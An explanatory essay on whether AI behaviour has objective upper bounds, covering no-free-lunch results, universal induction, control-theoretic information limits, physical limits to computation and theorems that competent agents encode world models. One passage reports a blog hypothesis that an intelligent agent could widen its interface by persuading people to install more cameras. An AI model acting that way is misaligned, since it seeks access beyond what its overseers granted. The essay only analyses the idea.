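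In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett proves that a policy's chance of meeting future demands is exactly proportional to its freedom when the rule for generating those demands doesn't penalise extra outputs. He acknowledges that exact correctness would need a rule that also specifies which outputs are forbidden.

The rule also determines how different demands count. Suppose two hosts each plan four dinners and can offer up to six dishes at each. The first host offers all six on the first evening and one on each of the other three. The second offers two every evening.

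| Menu | Dishes offered in total | Freedom | Chance of meeting a random selection every evening | Chance of meeting one random request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, one, one, one | 9 | 63 | 4.0 in a million | 9 in 24 |
| Two every evening | 8 | 81 | 5.1 in a million | 8 in 24 |

In the fourth column, the guests ask for a random non-empty selection of dishes each evening, and the host must offer every dish in it. This is Bennett's rule, and it ranks the menus by freedom. In the last column, the guests make a single request for one dish on one evening, and this reverses the ranking. Both rules treat all dishes alike and all evenings alike. Bennett notes that pooling all the demands in this way can reverse the order.

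His rule gives exact proportionality because it makes every combination of selections equally likely, and freedom is measured by counting the combinations a policy permits. The theorem is correct, but it assumes the weighting that makes counting these combinations give the right answer. The forager's problem also arises here, since we can count single dishes or whole combinations.

Bennett's experiments also show how much depends on how tasks are weighted. He trained small neural networks to produce outputs of twelve kinds, some much more common in the training data than others. He then compared two ways of choosing a network from the same pool, in thirty artificial worlds. The first was to pick the network that did best on data like the training data. The second was to take only the networks that came close to this best score and favour those with more freedom. He measured success by how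 often at least one of eight attempts matched the target.

| Choice of network | Original mix of outputs | All twelve outputs equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Best on data like the training data | 0.787 | 0.317 |
| Most freedom among good performers | 0.765 | 0.389 |

Selecting for freedom won in 29 of the 30 worlds when all outputs were equally common, but lost slightly on the original mix. In a weighted average of the two columns, freedom comes out ahead once the equal mix has more than about 23% of the weight. Bennett says he designed the experiment around this shift from an uneven mix to an even one, and that only the freedom-based method could look at unlabelled examples of the new cases. So the experiment supports keeping options open when rare outputs are likely to become common, but it doesn't show that they will.

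*The Wrong Razor* also shows that when an agent can't tell some cases apart, its lowest possible average regret equals a "weighted forgetting cost". Suppose the forager can't distinguish two berries, and 70% of the ones that look like this are edible. The best rule for this group still makes a mistake 30% of the time. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, discusses a quantity with the same symbol in one of Bennett's 2026 preprints and classes it as a weighted Bayes error, the error that remains under the best possible rule. The size of this error depends on how common each case is and how much each mistake matters, so it measures the effect of a body's limits only after somebody has supplied those weights.

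### The defence of universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorems and agree that simplicity depends on the choice of language, but they still defend Solomonoff's method. They measure a predictor's loss in bits. If it gave an outcome a probability of 1/8, it loses three bits when that outcome occurs. If a predictor combines several others and gives one of them a weight of 1/1,000, its total loss can exceed that one's by at most about ten bits, however long the data are. That is very little over a million predictions. Solomonoff's predictor combines all possible programs in this way, so it comes close to matching any program that has a reasonable weight.

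Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing weights that favour predictors that are *accessible* from the learner's "information vantage point", which is everything the learner already knows or can look up. *Hamlet* is long, but anyone who has a copy can specify its text in three words. They therefore give the universal computer access to all the learner's information and weight programs by their length on that computer. If the learner has a better programming language available, a short program can use it.

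They prove that the resulting predictor loses to another only to the extent that the other's code contains information about the data the learner didn't have, apart from a constant that depends on the universal computer. A program that contains next year's sports results would beat it easily, but nobody can write that program now except by luck. They also prove that no small program can create such information.

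This is a good reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. Solomonoff's method must do badly on some sequences, as every method must, but nobody with the same information had a practical way of predicting those sequences well. The reply also replaces the arbitrary choice of a reference machine with what we already know, which is closer to a fact because we don't choose it in the same way.

However, it has gaps as the basis for an upper bound on behaviour. The guarantee covers prediction, and an agent with a dogmatic prior can act badly even while its predictions remain excellent. The constant may also matter when there are few data. Ebtekar and colleagues say that one can choose the universal computer so that all their constants are small, but this is still a choice. An AI program's vantage point also includes its own code, so two systems with the same sensors and history could have different bounds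 if their programs differ. Counting only information that arrives through the inputs would avoid this, but the learner would then need a different prior to start from.

### Facts about the domain

Other writers think a learner does well when its bias fits its subject, and they don't look for a universal bias. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue this for neural networks that recognise images. In photographs, neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects, where brightness changes abruptly. The statistics also look much the same at different magnifications. Researchers found this kind of pattern in the 1990s in photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks succeed because they detect such features well, and that they may fail on data that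 lacks them.

A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, fits this view. Zhang's team replaced the labels on a set of images with random ones. Neural networks still learned the training examples almost perfectly, but they did badly on new images because the labels no longer followed any pattern. The same networks generalised well with the real labels, so their success depended on the relation between images and labels, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

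Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the classical advice to use a simple class of models doesn't depend on the world being simple. If a class is too limited to fit every possible set of labels and doesn't suit the problem, it will fit the training data badly, so the mismatch can be detected. Whether it suits the problem depends on what we know about the subject. They don't think the newer appeals to the simplicity of individual models have a comparable justification.

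If a good bias reflects facts, weighting situations by how often they actually arise might be objective, but the resulting upper bound would again hold only for one known environment. In photograph recognition, for example, there is a lowest possible error rate for a given mix of photographs, once we fix how often each label is correct for each photograph and count all mistakes equally. Frequencies also don't determine how much success in each situation should matter. Even a complete record of everything that ever happens wouldn't settle how many points of chess skill are worth a point of skill at comforting a child.

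### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude that no single scale of intelligence exists. They understand intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they see no non-arbitrary way to divide up goals and environments or to weight them. If a "Model X" divides thinking into types of task, weights them, and gives an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

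They point out that people are also specialists. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we are much worse than dolphins at echolocation. An AI system is likely to combine unusual strengths with unusual weaknesses, which they call "strange" intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show.

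Legg and Hutter's score is a Model X, and changing the reference machine gives a Model Y. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is informal, but the results on universal priors strongly support it, because they show that an equally universal score can almost reverse a ranking.

Some comparisons don't depend on how tasks are weighted. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one, any score that gives every task a positive weight will rank it higher. How often this happens depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If performance on ten tasks were unrelated, the chance that one of two systems would beat the other on all ten would be 1 in 512, and it would be much higher if abilities were closely linked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, is close to a claim of this kind, since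 it requires a system to greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". Such a claim doesn't require a single scale for people and machines, though somebody has to decide which domains are of interest.

If abilities are only partly ordered, an upper bound can be a list of ceilings, one for each environment. In the game with two coins, the highest possible chance of winning on the first guess is 50% if the coins are fair and 81% if they are biased. No single policy reaches both ceilings, but defining them requires no weights and no assumption about mechanism.

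One way to seek a single level is to judge each policy by its largest shortfall from these ceilings. This criterion, *minimax regret*, needs no probabilities for the environments. In the coin game, the best policy guesses one head about 28% of the time and two heads otherwise, which leaves it about 18 percentage points short in both games. With many environments, the criterion becomes much less informative. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and there are two actions. An environment gives no reward until the third action, then gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on if the agent's first three actions matched a secret code. There are eight such environments, one for each code, and every policy falls short by at least 0.7 in one of them. The criterion then measures protection against bad luck more than it measures anything resembling intelligence. It also treats a shortfall of 0.1 as equally bad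 in every environment, which is another judgement about how tasks count.

A more useful option is to name the tasks one cares about and find the frontier over those tasks alone. For a short list of tasks, this frontier can exclude many policies, unlike the frontier over all computable environments, which includes every policy. People who care about different tasks will get different frontiers, but they can check each other's without having to claim that their own list is neutral.

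## Limits set by sensing, computing power and physics

Without ranking policies across many tasks, some results set limits on what any system can achieve. These limits are based on what a controller needs, such as different responses, information, computing steps or energy, so most of them don't require weighting environments.

### Enough different responses

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published an early limit of this kind in 1956, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He presents it as a game between D, who causes disturbances, and R, who tries to regulate them. D picks a row of the table below. R sees the choice, picks a column, and wins if the row and column meet at *a*.

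| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R could play only α, all three outcomes would occur, and if R could play only two moves, at least two outcomes would occur.

No outcome appears twice in the same column, so each of R's moves produces a given outcome against only one of D's moves. If R has c moves, R can therefore produce that outcome against at most c of D's. If D has r moves, at least r/c different outcomes must occur. In logarithms, this is Ashby's *law of requisite variety*:

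V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Here V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. With eight disturbances (3 bits) and two responses (1 bit), there are at least four outcomes (2 bits).

If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by log k. *The Law of Requisite Variety* attributes this reduction to buffering. A tortoise's shell makes many different blows harmless even if the tortoise does nothing, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust.

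Ashby insists that the law does not depend on the properties of matter. It is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a table, so it assumes no mechanism and no new device can overturn it. But the law limits how many different outcomes occur without measuring how good they are, so a player who forced *c* every time would regulate the game perfectly even though *c* is a losing outcome.

### What one bit of observation is worth

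Ashby's regulator, R, has complete information about each move by the disturbance, D, but most controllers have only part of the information they need. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) calculates how much such partial information can improve control.

They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state of the system. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the actual one. The *mutual information* I(X;C) is the amount by which knowing the controller's state, C, reduces the entropy of the system's state, X. An *open-loop* controller acts without observing the system, while a *closed-loop* controller uses feedback from it. The result is

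ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes and ΔH_open is the most that an open-loop controller can remove. Each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy.

Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of four cups in a row. A controller must get it to the first position but can only rearrange the cups. Any fixed rearrangement leaves the ball equally likely to be in any position, so an open-loop controller removes no entropy.

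If the controller also has a one-bit sensor that shows whether the ball is in the left or right pair, it can swap the pairs whenever the ball is on the right. The ball then always ends up in the left pair, and one bit of entropy remains. No other rule removes more, because after either reading the ball has two equally likely positions, and rearranging cups can't merge two positions into one. For the same reason, the ball ends up in the first position at most half the time, compared with a quarter of the time without the sensor. These limits hold for any controller with this sensor, including a person, a clockwork toy or a superintelligent computer.

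The limit depends on the available actions as well as the sensor. If the controller could tilt the table so that the ball always rolled to the first position, it would remove both bits of uncertainty without using the sensor.

The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop controllers, one for each reading. The uncertainty left after the reading averages H(X) − I(X;C), and the action can reduce it by no more than open-loop control could. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does.

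Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the open-loop term as the largest reduction in entropy across all starting distributions, because a sensor reading changes the probabilities on which the action works. Suppose one action moves a ball in position 1 or 2 to position 1 and leaves the other positions alone. Another moves a ball in position 3 or 4 to position 1, and moves one from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 4. From four equally likely positions, either action alone removes only half a bit. But a controller that knows which pair contains the ball can always get it to position 1, which removes two bits, more than the half bit plus the one bit observed. The largest open-loop reduction across all starting distributions is one bit here, so the bound is two bits.

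### Using the information well

Calculating the bound requires specifying the system's states, their probabilities, the effects of the actions and what the sensor reveals, but not how the controller turns readings into actions. Processing a reading can't add information about the system, so the bound applies to every rule for choosing actions, whatever mechanism carries it out.

Some rules use the information much better than others. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The thermometer's errors are independent of this variation and have the same standard deviation, and both the temperature and the errors follow a bell curve. A system that corrects by the full measured deviation replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's error, so it removes no entropy, although the thermometer supplies half a bit of information. Correcting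 by half the measured deviation reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4 degrees and removes the full half bit. Touchette and Lloyd derive the general formula for this optimal fraction.

Over many steps, each measurement helps a controller only if it adds new information. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that correlated measurements remove at most as much entropy as independent ones. Checking the same pair of cups twice is no better than checking it once. Some systems also create uncertainty over time. If every available action doubles the range of states a chaotic system might be in, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the range from growing.

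*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a related biological limit on how well cells can control fluctuations in their molecule numbers with a given number of signalling events.

A controller can remove all the entropy from a system and still fail. Suppose it is meant to turn a switch off, and flips the switch whenever a sensor shows that it is on. If the sensor is always wrong, the switch ends up on every time. No entropy remains, but the result is the opposite of the goal. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general costs, which brings it closer to a bound on how well a controller performs.

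The bound sets a real limit without assuming a mechanism, but how objective it is depends on the states and probabilities used. If a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 8 units, dividing the range into whole units gives an entropy of 3 bits, and dividing it into half units gives 4. Resetting the quantity to zero therefore removes either 3 bits or 4, depending on the scale. This matters little when an engineer has a good reason to choose a particular scale, but a bound on intelligent behaviour in general would require somebody to choose a scale for every quantity.

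### Questions about one's own answer

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that no device can predict everything about the universe it is part of, even with unlimited information.

Wolpert describes an *inference device* by two functions of the universe's complete history. One gives its setup, such as the program and data in a computer, and the other gives its conclusion, which is yes or no. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setup with which the device correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history that contains that setup.

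No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" Answering yes would be wrong because its answer isn't no, and answering no would be wrong because its answer is no.

A question that a computer is bound to answer wrongly needn't mention the computer. Suppose a lamp will come on tomorrow if and only if a computer displays "no" today, and somebody asks the computer whether the lamp will come on. Whatever it displays will be wrong. More generally, in a deterministic universe one can take all the states in which the computer displays "yes", work out what each will become by tomorrow, and ask whether tomorrow's state will be outside that set. Giving the computer more time or putting the right answer in its program doesn't help. The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power, so it would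 also apply to a computer more powerful than any Turing machine.

Another device may be able to answer the same question easily, since anyone who reads the computer's display can predict the lamp. But two devices can't both infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, one could set the first device to always agree with the second, and the second to always disagree with the first. Their answers would then have to both match and differ.

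Wolpert's definition of control includes knowing what one has made happen, so these limits also apply to control. No device can control its own conclusion, and no two devices with independent setups can control each other's.

He also considers devices that are only sometimes right. Their accuracy can be measured on a scale where 1 is always correct and 0 is no better than chance. If two devices try to infer each other, and each has two equally likely setups that are independent of the other's, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4, so they can't both exceed 1/2.

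These results assume no mechanism and need no prior, but they are a weak upper bound on behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the lamp would be an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent answers, so every policy would be optimal there. The results rule out an agent that is always right, but we can infer little from them about how good an agent can be at everything else.

Wolpert also proposes an *inference complexity*, which measures how much one has to specify in a device's setup to guarantee correct answers about some quantity. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of reference machine, and he thinks his measure avoids this choice. His counterpart of a universal machine is a device that can emulate every other device. No two devices can emulate each other in his sense, so a universe contains at most one such device.

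There might be no universal device, in which case we would still have to choose a device for measuring complexity. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that the same task can be arbitrarily complex for one device and have almost the lowest possible complexity for another that can emulate it. The definition of inference complexity also requires us to choose how to measure the volume of a set of possible histories. Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with inference complexity would therefore not make the Legg–Hutter score objective.

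### The best program for a given machine

The limits described so far ignore the time a controller takes to decide, as does AIXI. A real agent may find the best move too late to use it.

Russell and Subramanian discuss several ways to take this into account. An agent with *calculative rationality* eventually finds the right action, but a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. *Metalevel rationality* requires choosing the best sequence of computations before acting, but making that choice also takes computation. They conclude that we should choose the program in advance. For a machine M and a set of environments **E**, the *bounded-optimal* program is

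l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**)

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and V is the expected value of running l on M. As with the chess computer described earlier, a best program exists because M can run only finitely many.

The programs determine which policies are *feasible* on M, meaning that M can produce each action when it is due. This is much stricter than computability, which only requires the right output eventually. For example, a program that searches every line of play to the end computes the best chess move, but it doesn't follow the best policy if it runs out of time before it finishes.

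In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three methods of choosing an action, and the better methods take longer. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the agent gets nothing if no method has finished by then. The table also shows what would happen on a machine twice as fast.

| Quality of the action | Seconds needed | Expected value | Expected value at double speed |
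|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

Running several methods in turn and using the best result so far does no better here. The upper bound is therefore 0.25 on the original machine and 0.455 on the faster one, and the best method differs between the two machines. An agent that needed no time to think would get 0.7.

Bounded optimality sets a level of performance that an actual program can reach, but it assumes a mechanism. Even with the machine fixed, someone has to decide what counts as success and how likely each environment is. Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which generalises the way complexity theory compares algorithms. Some programs meet this standard whatever the time constraints are, so it is less tied to a particular situation, but it doesn't set an exact numerical ceiling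 such as 0.25.

### Any machine made of matter

Physics suggests a more general bound on every machine anyone could build. In their survey of the route from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues list four physical limits that would apply to any such system.

| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle: heat released by erasing a bit | at least kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27°C) |
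| Bremermann's limit: speed of computation | at most mc²/h bits per second | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein bound: information in a region | at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for 1 kg in a one-litre sphere |
| Speed of light: speed of signals | c, about 300,000 km per second | at least 0.33 nanoseconds to cross 10 cm |

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is temperature, m is mass, E is total energy including mc², R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, h is Planck's constant and ħ is h/2π.

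Seth Lloyd, who worked on the control bound with Touchette, combined such limits in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. He imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". An elementary operation that takes time t requires an average energy of at least πħ/2t, so the laptop could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This is four times Bremermann's figure, because the two limits count slightly different things. Lloyd calculated that the laptop could store about 10³¹ bits, far below what the Bekenstein bound allows. To an outside observer, it would look like matter at about a billion degrees.

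Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, so operations that never merge two states into one needn't release any heat. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the principle to calculate a limit on how fast a computing facility can erase information. With 100 megawatts of usable power at 300 kelvin, a facility could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁸ bits per second.

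Physics also limits sensors. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Claude Shannon's formula for channel capacity, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), to the links inside AI hardware. B is the bandwidth, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A one-megahertz channel with an S/N of 1,000 can carry about 10 million bits per second. If a controller's only sensor uses this channel, Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits feedback to removing about 10 million extra bits of entropy per second.

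These limits are as objective as the physics behind them. They depend on physical constants, such as Planck's constant, and on quantities such as a machine's energy, size and temperature, but not on its design or on any choice of coding language or task weighting. However, they are limits per kilogram of matter or per watt of power, so somebody still has to specify how much matter and power an agent may use. The figures would also change if current physics turned out to be wrong.

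### From operations to behaviour

The physical limits are harder to interpret as limits on behaviour. The ultimate laptop could spend all of its 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second adding 1 to a counter. A limit on operations rules out a policy only if *every* mechanism for following that policy needs more operations than the limit allows.

By Shieber's method of calculation, a store of 10³¹ bits could hold a complete version of Block's lookup table for only about six seconds of conversation. Yet people talk sensibly for hours with brains that are nowhere near the physical limits, so a policy can be physically possible even when a complete table of it is too large to store.

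To rule out a policy, one would need to know the least computation it requires. Complexity theory studies such questions, and Genewein and colleagues include it in their list. But they point out that its limits often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions often work well with far less computation.

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that no amount of computation removes. Experiments on organisms or economies take time if nobody can simulate those systems accurately enough. Building things takes time and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be impossible to build. Measurements have finite precision. They say we can't easily use the list to predict whether a superintelligent system could do something specific, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

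One response is to put the physical limits into the definition of intelligence. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) defines intelligence as a bounded Turing machine that interacts with its environment and must use the energy Landauer's principle requires for erasing information. This would exclude AIXI. But the definition then includes a claim about mechanism, and Legg and Hutter's objection to including resource limits also applies, since somebody might discover a kind of computer that exceeds them.

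### Intelligence, power and access

In the game with the four cups, a one-bit sensor limits the chance of success to 1/2, and a two-bit sensor raises the limit to 1. The better sensor gives the controller more information about the world without making it cleverer. Similarly, more memory or electricity makes a machine more powerful but may not improve its decisions.

billjackson7, in *Interface-bound agents #2*, a blog post by a self-described newcomer to control theory, tries to separate these things by treating sensors and actuators as the boundary of an AI agent. What remains is estimating the state of the world from the readings and choosing outputs. The post concludes that this defines "processing" out of existence as a separate concept. It seems more accurate to say that the processing has moved into the estimating and choosing. Recovering sound from tiny vibrations in a silent video,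 one of the post's examples, takes no new sensor but a great deal of skill.

The post's main hypothesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a narrow interface with its environment will generally be able to widen it, for instance by persuading somebody to install more cameras. Touchette and Lloyd's bound holds for a given sensor and set of actions, so the bound for the original interface wouldn't limit what the agent could do after such a change. Over a longer period, getting better access is part of the task, and the limit on the agent's performance depends on which cameras and people the environment contains.

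Touchette and Lloyd's *efficiency* comes closer to measuring skill separately from access. It is the extra entropy that a controller removes through feedback, divided by the information it gathers. It can't exceed 1 when the open-loop term is zero, as it is when actions only rearrange or shift the possibilities. The heating system that corrects the full reading has an efficiency of 0, and the one that corrects half the reading has an efficiency of 1. But a two-line table of instructions also reaches 1 in the cup game, and so does the controller that always leaves the switch on.

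## What good behaviour implies about the mechanism behind it

A bound over policies assumes no mechanism, but perhaps only some mechanisms can get near it. In the cup game, a two-line table of instructions uses the one-bit sensor as well as anything could, so we can infer almost nothing about what is inside a controller from the fact that it reaches that limit. Harder tasks may be different, because doing nearly as well as possible on a wide range of them might require, for example, an internal model of the world. If so, any system near the bound would have such a model, even though the definition of the bound doesn't assume one.

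The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model of the world. In his view the world is its own best model, so a machine can keep sensing it and reacting.

### Reading a model off a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is competent at enough goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out how its environment behaves. Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed *transition probability*, and they define a *world model* as an approximation to these probabilities with bounded error. This definition is narrower than common usage. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist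 Agents* (2026), people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and its meaning remains ambiguous.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is called its *depth*. They can also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a long repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

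Two numbers describe the agent's competence, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the upper bound, which is the best chance any policy has. If the upper bound is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 0.45.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, after which the door closes again. We want to find this probability by questioning the agent. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

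- press a red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open *at most* k times; or
- press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open *more than* k times.

The agent commits itself with its first action, so its choice of button shows which alternative it favours.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
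| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Blue |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

An optimal agent switches to red at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10 and shows that the true probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. This doesn't require watching the agent pull the lever. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities.

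A less competent agent gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, it may choose an option only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it might first choose red at 2, 3 or 4.

### How accurate the model has to be

For a transition with probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten pulls of the lever make a goal of depth 21, because each pull adds two steps and the button adds one. For p = 0.3, the formula gives these maximum errors:

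| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds at goals with 2,001 steps only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would, its policy still determines the probability to within 0.05. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

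The policy may still contain little information about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at depth 201 is about 0.003, even for an optimal agent, so the estimate could be zero. If all the agent's goals concern only the next step, its policy need not determine any of the probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two actions to open a door immediately only has to know which is more likely to work, so it will make the same choice whether their chances are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.1.

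Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to reliably pursue goals that take many steps is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. The difficulty of learning about the world therefore limits what trained agents can do, whatever their design. The limit is loose, because an agent may also have to learn how to use what it knows.

An experiment tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals built from 50 attempts or fewer, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. All the agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment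 shows that a model can be recovered from outside, but it doesn't show that an agent designed without one will acquire one.

### What it means to contain a model

The theorem is about policies, so it applies to a lookup table too. A table that lists "blue, blue, blue, red" for k = 0 to 3 encodes the door's probability as well as a planner does, although the table never calculates anything with that probability. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Any mechanism with such a policy must hold the information somewhere, such as in a table's entries, a network's weights or a circuit's wiring.

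An older result established even less. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy could be to take the same action in every state, like tilting the table in the cup game, and would then contain no information about the state.

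*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the newer theorem to agents that choose randomly, provided that δ is below 1/2. The proof needs this condition because an agent that chose between red and blue by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, and an observer could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent.

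Surprisingly, the result extends to hidden states. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, a sufficiently competent policy still determines the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so moving at random is optimal after the first action. The agent needs information about the environment only to choose between the alternatives. The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without observing that it has.

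If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to encode the hidden part of the world. This matters for a bound defined only by inputs and outputs, because it can't reward an agent for reaching a state that doesn't affect any input. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the environment one could then recover.

An agent's policy may also fail to determine some causal facts. In one of the two houses described earlier, closing the curtains switches the lamp on, while in the other, switching the lamp on closes the curtains. If the agent can't change one without the other, its policy can be optimal for every goal without determining which is the cause. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, in which an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in the environment itself.

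### Whether short mechanisms have to be agents

A stronger claim is that good behaviour requires a mechanism to be organised in a particular way. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question now known as the *agent structure problem*. Behaviour is agent-like if it steers events towards a specific outcome they wouldn't otherwise have reached. In John Wentworth's version, agent-like structure means an internal world model and a search process. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes the theorem he hoped to prove, that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has such a model and search process.

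*Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". Alex Altair, who led a team on it at the AI Safety Camp in 2024, tried to make it more exact in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. He considers policies that are nearly optimal across many environments and limits the length of their descriptions. The limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, which would otherwise be obvious counterexamples.

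Suppose a driver in a town with 100 junctions has to visit a list of them in order. A table with a separate route for each starting point and each list needs 10,000 entries for lists of one stop, 100 million for three stops and a trillion for five. A map that records where each of four streets leads from each junction has only 400 entries, and one search program can use it for lists of any length. A limit on the mechanism's size would therefore exclude the full table and allow the map.

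But it might also allow mechanisms that never search. The driver could store the next turn for every pair of junctions, in about 10,000 entries, and deal with the stops one at a time. A stricter limit would exclude this table too, but if the streets form a regular grid, an even shorter rule works without a map or a search: drive east or west to the right street, then north or south. So a limit on length excludes complete tables more easily than it forces a mechanism to plan, and the result depends on how irregular the environment is. A limit on time could instead favour tables over search, since looking up a stored turn is usually faster than searching.

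The limit also has to apply to the mechanism itself. A route-finding program and a complete table of its answers have the same policy, so the shortest description of that policy is the same for both. Excluding the table requires measuring the size of the table itself, as Shieber did when he limited a machine's storage in response to Block. A claim that short mechanisms are probably agents also needs a probability distribution over mechanisms, which raises the same problem as weighting tasks.

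If the conjecture were true, it would help predict behaviour. *Behavior versus structure* points out that agent-like behaviour on some inputs doesn't imply similar behaviour on others, whereas agent-like structure does.

### What a record of behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment. They generously assume that the agent chooses whatever its causal model of the world predicts will be best, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed the agent. They call the second assumption *grounding*.

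In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prefers B. Now suppose it has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them that level of blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything observed so far but make different predictions for these new patients.

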